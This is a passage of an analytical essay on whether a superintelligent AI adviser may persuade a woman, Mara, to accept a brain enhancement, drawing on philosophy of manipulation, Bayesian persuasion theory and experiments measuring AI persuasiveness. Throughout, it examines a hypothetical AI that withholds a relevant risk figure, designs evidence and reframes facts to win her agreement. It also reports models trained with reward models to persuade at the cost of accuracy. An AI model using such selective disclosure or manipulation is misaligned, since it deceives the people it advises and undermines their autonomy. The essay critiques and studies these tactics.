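Breakey thinks rational manipulation wrongs the listener in three ways, all connected with autonomy. One is that the listener hasn't consented to it. People who discuss a decision normally want to hear everything they would consider relevant, and a persuader usually presents herself as frank and well informed because this makes her more convincing. Mara has agreed to that kind of conversation, but she is hearing only selected reasons.

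Rational manipulation also fails to respect her as a thinker. The AI expects her to draw the wrong conclusion from a fact, so it withholds the fact when it could have told her and argued with her about what it shows. Learning the fact later could easily overturn her conclusion. If she felt like somebody else in the third month and then learned that the AI had known this might happen, she would have good reason to stop trusting it just when she needed advice about reversing the procedure.

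Breakey's remaining objection is that even someone who demonstrably reasons better has no right to rule over another person's thoughts or actions, because each person's reason is there to govern her own life. This objection applies to a superintelligence as much as to anyone else. Breakey also warns that persuaders tend to overrate their own judgment, but that worry has less force against an AI whose prediction we have assumed to be accurate.

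Breakey considers several defenses of rational manipulation. One is that people put up with jingles, perfume and attractive models in advertisements, so perhaps they should put up with rational manipulation too. He replies that a listener can step back from a jingle and think, whereas rational manipulation interferes with the thinking itself, where she doesn't expect it. Another defense is that Mara is responsible for her own beliefs and could have looked up the figure. But she doesn't know there is anything to look up, and the victim of a lie could often have checked as well. Breakey would accept this defense if the AI left out only what it knew Mara already knew.

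The defense closest to the AI's own thinking is that true beliefs matter and that Mara will choose better without the figure. The philosopher Stephen John makes a similar argument about science. He thinks laypeople have a false picture of how scientists work, so openness about normal practices can make them doubt well-supported climate findings. He argues that experts should communicate in whatever way serves the public's interest in having true beliefs. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. He concedes that good consequences might justify rational manipulation in rare, urgent cases where a great deal is at stake. Mara has a great deal at stake, but her case is not urgent.

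Breakey argues that teachers may leave things out for young children because children have a weaker claim to decide for themselves, and because a good education eventually enables them to judge whether their teachers chose well. A defender of the AI might say that Mara is like a child compared with it, but she is a competent adult, and being less intelligent than the AI does not change that. The enhanced Mara might later understand and endorse what the AI did, but she would be judging it with a mind that the procedure had changed.

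### A different case for each listener

The AI may also be advising many other people who have refused the enhancement. It could tell Mara about memory loss and a violinist about how quickly enhanced people learn new pieces, choosing for each the true reasons most likely to persuade them.

Mitchell and Douglas discuss this kind of tailoring using an example from Claudia Mills. A politician visiting a conservative neighborhood hit by recession talks about jobs and leaves out his support for gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian group about that support, but not about his planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he is choosing the topics that will win votes rather than those that matter most to each audience, and that the conservative voters may care about gay rights as much as they care about jobs. He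 may therefore mislead both groups, and arguably treats them as less than moral equals, even if every reason he gives is a good one.

In *A Too Intimate Internet*, Mitchell (2024) explains why selecting true reasons misleads people. He draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that listeners expect a speaker to be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires. If a passer-by tells a driver that the station is at the end of the next road, but not that the road is one-way and closed to her, he has said nothing false. She will still think she can drive there, because she assumes he would have mentioned any obstacle. Voters who see only some of a candidate's arguments likewise assume they have been told everything relevant about what the candidate stands for.

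Mitchell argues that Grice's view that speakers should be brief does not excuse selection in online campaigns, because they show people the same chosen message over and over and could have used that space for the other arguments. An AI that raised memory loss with Mara in five separate conversations would also have had time for the arguments it left out.

But the candidate's selection of arguments matters mainly because the missing ones would have revealed policies that some voters dislike. If the AI doesn't tell Mara how fast she could learn the violin, it hides nothing that she would hold against the enhancement. Such tailoring seems fairly harmless unless the AI also selects which drawbacks she hears about.

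In *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, Marin (2024) accepts Mitchell and Douglas's conclusion but pays more attention to the listener's situation. Someone looking online for a healthier diet finds one camp recommending fat and another recommending carbohydrates, both citing real studies about which blood marker matters most. She can't judge the strength of their reasons, so she may side with whichever camp reaches her first. Marin thinks she should recognize that she lacks the skills to settle the dispute, stay agnostic, and follow her doctor's advice.

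This would help Mara with some questions, such as the risks of surgery. It wouldn't help her judge how much she should mind becoming a different sort of person, because doctors have no special expertise in that. The best expert available to her on the technical questions may also be the AI that is trying to persuade her.

### Designing the evidence

In the cases so far, the AI has held back something it knows. But economists have shown that a speaker who controls what he finds out can steer a perfectly rational listener even if he tells her all of it.

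*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why. She revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

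The same reasoning applies to an assessment of whether the enhancement would suit people like Mara. Suppose the designer of the assessment, whom economists call the sender, wants everyone to accept. For each person, the prior chance that the enhancement suits her is p, and she accepts if the evidence raises that chance to t or more. As an illustration, take 100 such people, with p = 0.3 and t = 0.5.

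1. Without any assessment, nobody accepts, because 0.3 is below 0.5.
2. A perfect assessment would pick out the 30 people whom the enhancement suits, and those 30 would accept.
3. The sender instead designs an assessment that passes all 30 of them, and also passes 30 of the other 70.
4. Each of the 60 people who pass knows that half of all passes are wrong. Her chance of being suited is now exactly 0.5, so she accepts.
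5. The 40 people who fail know for certain that the enhancement doesn't suit them. They refuse, as they would have done anyway.

Bayes's rule requires only that people's beliefs after the assessment average out to what they were before. Here 60 percent of people now put the probability at 0.5 and 40 percent put it at 0, which averages to the original 0.3. The sender loses nothing when the second group becomes more pessimistic, because they were already refusing. He therefore gives that group all the bad news and spreads the good news over as many people as he can.

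In general, if the assessment passes a share q of the people whom the enhancement does not suit, someone who passes has a p / (p + (1 − p)q) chance of being suited. The sender raises q until this chance falls to t. The share of people who pass, p + (1 − p)q, is then p/t, and a fraction 1 − t of those who pass accept by mistake.

| Per 100 people, with p = 0.3 | Accept at 0.5 or above | Accept at 0.9 or above |
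|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 0 accept | 0 accept |
| Perfect assessment | 30 accept, none by mistake | 30 accept, none by mistake |
| Assessment designed to maximize acceptance | 60 accept, 30 of them by mistake | About 33 accept, about 3 of them by mistake |

A high threshold, such as the 90 percent chance Mara might reasonably insist on before a permanent change to her brain, protects people well because it leaves the sender very little room to sway them. But on average, neither group gains anything from the designed assessment. A person at her threshold finds accepting and refusing equally attractive. Those who pass therefore do no better by their own standards than if they had refused, whereas a perfect assessment would have helped them.

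Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a design in advance and then reports the result truthfully. They think this is realistic in some settings. Medical researchers, for example, must register a clinical trial before they enroll anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. Under a rule like that, a prosecutor must report what his investigation finds, but he can still choose an investigation that is unlikely to find much in the defendant's favor.

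The sender also has to know p and t. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops part of this assumption by considering an inexperienced prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know the prior probability of guilt. An AI that has advised Mara for years would probably have a good idea of both numbers. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would work better for the sender with a listener who reasons this well, so his chance of persuading her can't exceed p/t.

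Unlike the prosecutor, Mara's adviser wants people to accept only if the enhancement suits them. If it were unsure whether the enhancement suited someone, a perfect assessment would serve its purpose best. But if it were already certain that the enhancement suited Mara, it would regard any unfavorable result as misleading and would have a motive to choose tests that rarely produced one. Its sincerity would then lead it to behave much like the prosecutor.

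### What silence reveals

Listeners can sometimes defend themselves by being suspicious of what a speaker leaves out. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied disclosure games, in which speakers must tell the truth "but not necessarily the whole truth", as Kamenica and Gentzkow put it.

Suppose a scan scores how well the enhancement would suit Mara, from 1 to 10. The AI can show her the score or withhold it, but can't fake it. She knows that the AI has the score and wants her to accept. If the score were 10, the AI would show it, so she can infer from silence that it is 9 or less. An AI with a 9 would therefore show it too, to stop her from suspecting something lower. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on, until she can take silence to mean a score of 1, and the AI gains nothing by hiding a higher one.

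This kind of suspicion protects a listener from a sender who hides the result of an investigation, but not from one who chooses which investigation to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that their results still hold if the sender may conceal what he found, as long as the listener knows which investigation he ran and the sender can't misreport the findings.

It doesn't help Mara with the one-in-five figure, because she doesn't know that anybody collected it. The AI doesn't mention the figure, but it also doesn't mention countless drawbacks that don't exist, and she can't tell the two kinds of omission apart. If she assumed the worst about everything the AI left out, she would have to reject all its recommendations, including the good ones. She could do better by asking whether it has left out anything she would want to know. An AI that isn't allowed to lie would then have to tell her or decline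 to answer, and declining would give her some evidence that it had left something out.

The more facts there are, the more ways the AI has to choose among them. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) treats the choice as a search problem and asks whether any selection from a set of true facts would raise the listener's belief in some claim above a certain level. Each fact can change the significance of the others, so a persuader can't judge them one at a time, and thirty facts allow more than a billion selections. Wojtowicz proves that the problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly find one in every case.

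He suggests that this is partly why lawyers and other professional persuaders need so much skilled labor. It also means that even a superintelligence might fail to find the best selection in the hardest cases, though it could search much further than a human adviser. Other cases are easy, such as picking the favorable results from a large set of random ones. Wojtowicz's listener updates on the facts she hears without allowing for how the speaker chose them. Mara could check that the facts she is given support the enhancement and still not know whether the missing ones would reverse the conclusion.

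### Interpreting facts she already knows

A persuader may succeed without hiding or revealing anything, by offering a new interpretation of facts the listener already has. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies this kind of persuasion.

In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. She begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. If a single rate governs all five start-ups, she should give a sixth start-up a 57 percent chance of success. A persuader then suggests that the rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count, and her estimate rises to 80 percent.

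Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people prefer whichever interpretation makes the known facts more probable. The investor's original interpretation gave this exact record a 1.7 percent chance of occurring, and the persuader's gives it 8.3 percent. The investor therefore prefers the persuader's interpretation, although it is false in the example. The persuader could make it fit the record better because he could choose where to place the change after seeing where the failures fell.

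Something similar could happen to Mara. Perhaps she regretted the first two big changes she made in her life and was glad of the next three. The AI might point out that she was very young when she made the first two. She already knew that, but the reminder may make her feel much more confident that another big change would turn out well.

This kind of persuasion has limits. An interpretation that fits the facts very well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give people little reason to change their minds. No persuader could convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw shows that a player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. But when the facts are very random, listeners often find a false interpretation more convincing than the true one, even if they hear both. More facts can make this worse, since a longer record gives the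 persuader more points at which to claim that something changed. Persuaders also do better when they can privately tailor their message to each listener, as a personal AI adviser can.

These results are theoretical and assume a fairly passive listener. She doesn't invent interpretations or take into account that the persuader can choose one after seeing the facts. Mara might do both. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results broadly hold when listeners are more skeptical of persuaders whose interests differ from their own, but Mara has no obvious reason for such skepticism toward an AI that wants what is good for her.

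The prosecutor's judge never does worse on average than she would have done without his evidence, but a listener who accepts somebody else's interpretation can. In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect on the listener into what she would gain by moving from her original interpretation to the true one, and what she gains or loses by adopting the persuader's instead of the true one. If Mara's original view of her life was correct, the AI can't make her better off and may make her worse off. This still wouldn't be rational manipulation on Breakey's definition, because the AI has suppressed nothing and Breakey allows speakers to frame the evidence.

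### Requiring the AI to argue against itself

One remedy is to require the AI to present the strongest case against its own conclusion. It would then have to tell Mara about the one in five only if that fact belongs in the case, so somebody would have to decide which facts are relevant.

The AI left the figure out because it thought the figure would mislead Mara, so the requirement achieves little if the AI decides by its own standards. A regulator could instead draw up a standard list of drawbacks. Outsiders could easily check whether the AI had covered the list, but the list would omit anything that mattered only to Mara. She can't write it herself, since she doesn't know what to put on it.

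Breakey's definition suggests applying the listener's standards to what the speaker knows. The AI is unusually well placed to do this, because it could decide to hide the one in five only after predicting that Mara would care about it. The rule could therefore be that the AI must tell her any fact it is inclined to leave out because it would make her less likely to agree.

The AI could still argue that Mara shouldn't give the fact much weight, because the strange feeling nearly always fades. Mara might answer that this is exactly what she fears, since someone who had gradually become another person would also stop feeling strange. The AI had attributed the reaction it expected from her to poor reasoning, but she would be disagreeing with it about what the fact means for her. It might never have learned this if it had kept quiet.

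Her standards can't settle everything, though. Breakey doesn't think scientists have to bring up pseudoscience whenever a listener might find it persuasive, because nobody could reasonably expect them to. He is less sure about doctors. Patients expect doctors to concentrate on medical science, but because doctors must obtain informed consent, patients also expect to hear whatever the doctor believes they would find relevant. Mara's adviser is probably closer to a doctor, since it wants her to agree to a procedure and her reasons for refusing are not mainly scientific.

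The AI might also know thousands of facts that she would consider minor reasons against the enhancement. Telling her all of them could hide more important facts. The AI should start with the facts that would matter most to her and let her decide when she has heard enough.

Disclosure would not cover evidence the AI chose not to gather. Mara, or someone acting for her, would need a say in which tests to run, and the AI should tell her which ones it decided against. When it interprets evidence, it should also give her the most plausible rival interpretation and say how many interpretations it tried. Even that may not be enough if Schwartzstein and Sunderam are right that a false interpretation can be more persuasive than the true one. Since the AI would be writing both sides, it could also make the opposing case logically strong but easy to forget. A separate AI could argue that side, if Mara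 were able to judge between them.

The requirement could also do harm. Some people who hear about the one in five will refuse an enhancement they would have been glad to have, and the AI may be right that Mara is one of them. But if the clinic's offer stays open, she can reverse a mistaken refusal at any time, whereas surgeons can undo a mistaken acceptance only within the first year.

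## How persuasive AI systems have proved in experiments

How much weight Mara's agreement deserves depends partly on how easily the AI could have persuaded her even if the enhancement did not suit her. Nobody can test this with a superintelligence, but researchers have measured how much current AI systems change people's opinions and choices in conversation, and have compared them with very good human persuaders. Their results suggest that AI systems already have a limited form of superhuman persuasion, the ability to change minds more reliably than the most skilled human persuaders.

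### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, a listener rated her agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner trying to persuade her, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell her whether her partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

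Most of the human persuaders had time to prepare and good reasons to try hard. The tournament winners came from the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed at the same task. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

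| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI models shifted listeners by about 13 points on average. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50 percent more factual claims, but they did not become measurably more persuasive.

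In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, increased it by 21 pence.

These conversations were between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI might not be more persuasive than a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts. But in Mara's case the AI is the trusted adviser, so the experiments could understate its influence on her.

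### The amount of information

The AI models in these experiments wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was.

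Earlier experiments had similar results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Differences in the number of factual claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75 percent among models with their developers' own training.

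The researchers also trained models to persuade. One method used a reward model, a second model that had learned from about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn the first model drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one the reward model rated highest. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of the leading commercial models. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion.

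The reward model fails Klenk's test for manipulation, as does the AI that searched for the argument most likely to move Mara. Such a system therefore already exists, although it chooses among a dozen replies rather than thousands of arguments.

Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving models information about listeners' views, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added less than half a point on average. An AI that has advised Mara for years knows far more about her, including what happened to her mother, so this result doesn't rule out that its knowledge would help it persuade her.

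The experiments also don't show why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the reason that matters to a particular listener. It could be reasonable to change one's mind in either case. But listeners may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, and a speaker who can produce arguments on demand can easily exploit that habit.

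### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the methods which made AI models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. They rated more than 466,000 claims with an AI fact-checker, which they compared with professional human fact-checkers.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | Up 2.3 points across all models | Down from 78 to 62 percent for GPT-4o of March 2025 |
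| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 percentage points |
| Imitating successful conversations (open-source models) | No clear change | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with that of March 2025 | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 percentage points |

Overall, the fact-checker rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift opinions by about 16 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

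The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest adviser that could think of twenty-five true and relevant things to say might therefore be as persuasive as a careless one that mixed in several false claims.

In the 2026 experiments, how strongly listeners felt that a partner had lied or made things up had almost nothing to do with what share of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Their sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less, but Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that listeners mostly could not tell the difference. Mara would probably be no better at telling,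 and her feeling that she had learned something from the AI would not show that she had.

### How much of the change lasted

A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's conversations still had 36 to 42 percent of their original effect. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 of the listeners rated the same policies again that September, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave listeners from the charity experiment a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and found no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

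The AI's effect faded no faster than the humans', even though the AI sent long messages so quickly that listeners had little time to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to be less durable, so this is weak evidence that the AI's listeners thought about its arguments at least as well as the humans' listeners did.

Fading matters more when the opinion is about surgery than when it is about policy. If Mara's new opinion of the enhancement faded at a similar rate, most of it would be gone within a year, but the procedure would soon be permanent. Her enhanced mind might keep the opinion for other reasons. It would be a better test to ask her again some months after the conversation, before anyone operated. The AI would have to avoid the subject in the meantime, because nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

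### Choices about money and supplements

Opinions about government policy are a poor guide to what people will do with their own money or bodies. A study by Akbulut and colleagues comes closer to Mara's case. It had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India consider a policy, divide an imaginary sum between two fictitious investment funds, or choose between two fictitious health supplements. One sleep tablet, for example, worked within twenty minutes for 90 percent of users but left 30 percent groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and milder.

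Some participants discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to favor one side. Others turned over cards that were also slanted toward one side, so the experiment compares an AI with biased reading material rather than with no influence. The table gives the percentage of people who started on the opposite side and switched to the favored one, calculated from the published counts.

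| Choice | Slanted cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | About 49 |
| Investment | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health supplement | 46 | 41 | 55 |

Telling the AI to use manipulative cues clearly changed how many people switched only in the health experiment. In the policy experiment, the only one in which the researchers counted the cues, 30 percent of the AI's replies contained at least one with instructions to use them, and 9 percent did without. This difference had little effect on how many people changed sides. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, but this may only be because the AI tried them on stubborn listeners. A developer who removed every such cue might therefore improve the AI's conduct without making it much less persuasive.

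The weaker results for health offer little reassurance. The cards were more effective there than in the other experiments, perhaps because they were presented as reviews by other users. Participants also found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive about supplements, possibly because of its developer's safeguards on health topics. The AI did not make people significantly more willing than the cards did to give up part of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement.

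The investment experiment also suggests that agreement may be weak evidence that a choice suits someone. The AI argued for the risky fund with some people and the stable fund with others, as instructed, regardless of their needs. Most people who had initially favored the other fund switched. Akbulut and colleagues report the results for both directions together, so the AI may have been much better at arguing for one fund than for the other. But if it was roughly as good at both, a person's switch is almost no evidence of which fund was right for her.

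### People who hesitate over a vaccine

Vaccination is perhaps the closest real decision to Mara's that researchers have studied with chatbots. It is a medical procedure for healthy people, many of whom hesitate over it, and it can't be undone. But unlike Mara's enhancement, it prevents disease.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a trial involving 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in China, where families mostly pay for the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine themselves. The researchers randomly assigned whole school classes to either two weeks with a chatbot or usual care. By the end, 7.1 percent of parents in the chatbot group had got their daughters vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent in the other group. Almost half of the chatbot group had also consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with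 18 percent of the other group.

This is a substantial effect on behavior, but more than nine in ten parents in the chatbot group still had not acted. Many of those who did may never have objected to the vaccine and just not got round to it. They were also deciding for their daughters rather than themselves. The large increase in consultations is also encouraging, because it suggests that the chatbot sent many parents to someone who could check what it had told them. Mara's adviser could likewise send her to someone who could check its claims.

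An older trial chose people who were closer to refusing. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* covers 2,045 adults in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore who were responsible for children or elderly people who had missed or delayed vaccination. After a week with a chatbot, users in some groups were more likely than non-users to have become less willing to accept vaccination or less confident in the vaccine. Among those responsible for children in Hong Kong, 26 percent of users had become less willing, compared with 12 percent of non-users. In Singapore, 29 percent of users had lost confidence in the vaccine's safety, compared with 10 percent of non-users. But users in Thailand were less likely than non-users to lose confidence in the vaccine's effectiveness, and the Hong Kong group responsible for elderly people showed no significant change.

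That trial took place in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and its chatbots were probably much less capable than current ones. Some chatbots also hardly argue at all. The one in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* sent prewritten lessons and reminders twice a week. A reminder can get a willing person to an appointment, but it wouldn't persuade Mara, who hasn't forgotten the clinic's offer.

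### What an opinion score leaves out

None of these experiments tested a superintelligence or asked anyone to accept a permanent change to her mind that she had firmly refused. They also mostly report averages. If Mara rated the enhancement at 15 out of 100 and an AI moved her by the 26.5 points that researchers in 2025 thought possible for people who disagreed, she would be at 41.5 and would still say no. A superintelligence might move her much further, but the experiments give no basis for saying how far. They also show that people who wanted to beat an AI, and had practiced against it, could not match it.

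A change of opinion also doesn't show whether someone reasoned well. Two listeners may both move by 13 points, one because she learned a relevant fact and the other because she was tired of disagreeing. Researchers could learn more by giving each person a choice in which one option clearly suits them better, and having the AI argue for the better option with half of the people and the worse one with the rest. The difference between the AI's two success rates would show how much listeners' own judgment still affected their choices.

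### Whether honest persuasion would be superhuman

An AI that never lied, exaggerated or exploited a weakness could arguably still be superhumanly persuasive. The easiest way to get someone to do something is often to show her that it is in her interest, and this is easiest when it really is. A very intelligent system could find far more actions that benefit both itself and the other person than any human could. Dishonest methods could only add to the influence it gained this way.

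On this view, a persuader is like a trader who profits by connecting buyers with sellers. When Lyndon Johnson led the Democrats in the US Senate, he looked for ways to trade its 203 committee seats so that senators got seats they preferred and became indebted to him. An AI could arrange such bargains among millions of people. Each person might be right to accept hers, even if all of them would have preferred the AI not to become so powerful.

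Critics doubt that the truth is so persuasive. Exaggeration is often easier. A frightened child is more likely to get on a fairground ride after seeing another child enjoy it than after hearing that it is safe. Years of public health campaigns promoting exercise have had limited success, while fad diets spread quickly. Johnson himself badgered and threatened senators as well as offering them good deals.

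Defenders reply that liars lose credibility with people they deal with repeatedly, and that watching another child enjoy the ride is honest evidence. They also say that people who prefer chocolate today to better health in thirty years are acting on their actual interests, so a campaign that offers the opposite is a bad deal for them. They add that fad diets give people a sense of control and of belonging to a group.

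The reply about chocolate weakens the argument when we apply it to Mara. If her interests are whatever she is disposed to act on, the lower bound concerns things she would readily accept once somebody pointed them out. But the AI's case rests on her idealized preference, which may be as remote from her present motives as a long, healthy old age is from the motives of someone on the couch. Honest argument could fail with her for the same reason health campaigns fail.

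The market maker can also choose what to propose, whereas Mara's adviser wants her to accept one particular procedure. The adviser could try to improve the offer, for instance by persuading the clinic to develop a milder version or make the procedure reversible for longer. Mara might well accept that, but she would be agreeing to a different procedure from the one she refused, and the AI would have changed her options as well as given her reasons.

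## Arguments the listener cannot check

Suppose the AI argues for the enhancement and Mara can find nothing wrong with its case. If a friend had made the same case, her failure to find a flaw would be a good reason to believe him. But the AI can find, choose and test arguments far better than she can check them, and perhaps it could have made an equally convincing case for refusing. She therefore has to judge how strongly her being convinced suggests that the argument is right, and she can't do that just by rereading it.

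### How much a convincing argument proves

Suppose that before the conversation Mara thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the enhancement suits her. An advocate would convince her with probability a if it does suit her, and with probability b if it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, once he has convinced her, her estimate should be 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b). The invented numbers below show how much that estimate depends on b.

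A good human advocate might convince 60 percent of the people whom the enhancement suits and 20 percent of those it doesn't. Out of 100 people in Mara's position, he would convince 18 of the 30 it suits and 14 of the 70 it doesn't. The enhancement suits 18 of those 32, so if he convinces Mara, her estimate that it suits her should rise to 0.56.

A superhuman advocate who is indifferent to the truth might convince 99 percent of the people whom enhancement suits and 98 percent of the others. Nearly everyone would then agree, but only about 30 percent of them would be right. If this advocate convinces Mara, her estimate that enhancement suits her should stay at 0.30, although she may feel far surer than the human advocate could have made her. If either advocate failed to convince her, her estimate should fall to about 0.18. But the human advocate fails with 68 people in 100, while the superhuman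 one fails with fewer than two.

Mara's adviser is not indifferent to the truth, and she has some reason to think so. Suppose she sees a 90 percent chance that it argues only for what is true, and succeeds 99 percent of the time when it does, and a 10 percent chance that it is the indifferent advocate. If the enhancement suits her, the AI will convince her 99 percent of the time either way. If it doesn't, only the indifferent advocate would argue for it, so b, the chance that she is convinced anyway, is only 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.098. Once convinced, she should raise her estimate that the enhancement suits her to about 0.81.

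Almost all of that rise comes from her trust in the AI, before she has heard any of the argument. Once the AI tells her which side it will argue for, she can already put the chance at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), which is 0.811. Hearing the whole case and finding it convincing raises the chance only to 0.812.

| How sure Mara is that the AI argues only for what is true | What her estimate should be once it convinces her |
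|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.30 |
| 50 percent | 0.46 |
| 90 percent | 0.81 |
| 95 percent | 0.90 |
| 99 percent | 0.98 |

Trusting the AI's motives isn't enough. An AI that always meant well, but wrongly thought the enhancement suited one in ten of the people it doesn't suit, would also leave Mara at 0.81. The case assumes the AI has predicted her preferences accurately, but she can't know that.

### Understanding the argument or trusting its author

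Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify the layperson in believing its conclusion. In direct justification, she has good grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she infers from how the expert argues that he probably knows the subject and is therefore probably right. She then has reason to think he has good reasons, without having those reasons herself.

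Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a layperson can too. The AI might tell Mara that she has always enjoyed learning languages, which she can confirm from memory. It might also tell her that her attachment to her friends would survive a large change in how she thinks, which she can't confirm. If the AI's conclusion depends on the second claim, she is trusting the AI even if she has checked everything else.

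If Mara can check an argument completely, she needn't worry about how persuasive its author is. If the AI gave her a short proof in arithmetic, she could check each line and catch any false step, however eloquent the AI was. The 98 percent success rate depends partly on Mara and the subject, because it assumes that she finds false arguments about the enhancement almost as convincing as true ones.

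Few arguments about how to live resemble proofs, because a new fact can overturn them even when every premise is true. Goldman points out that a layperson usually doesn't know most of the facts that could undermine an expert's argument. Mara might understand each step of the AI's case and still not know of an objection that would change her mind. John Stuart Mill thought that someone who can't answer the opposing reasons has no grounds for preferring either opinion. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, suggests that this standard is too demanding for one person, but thinks something has gone badly wrong if nobody in a society can give the reasons on both sides.

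### Judging the speaker

If Mara has to rely on trust, she needs evidence about the AI. Goldman suggests looking at how experts perform in argument, whether other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

The listener learns least from how well a speaker argues. An expert who rebuts all of his rival's points, while the rival rebuts none of his, may well know more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge even in people, since coaching can produce them. An AI would answer quickly and smoothly whether or not it was right.

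Mara could ask other AI systems for a second opinion. Goldman uses Bayes's rule to show that a second adviser's agreement adds nothing if that adviser is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, as with a guru's devoted followers. Suppose Mara is 0.81 confident that her adviser is right, and she consults another system that would endorse the adviser's view 95 percent of the time if it was right. The system's endorsement should leave her confidence at 0.81 if it would endorse a wrong view equally often, but raise it to 0.89 if it would endorse a wrong view only 50 percent of the time.

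Two copies of one model would therefore give her little more evidence than one. Different models may also share mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, Mara would do better to consult a system that examines her adviser's reasons and looks for objections the adviser missed. Goldman thinks this is one way a second opinion can gain some independence.

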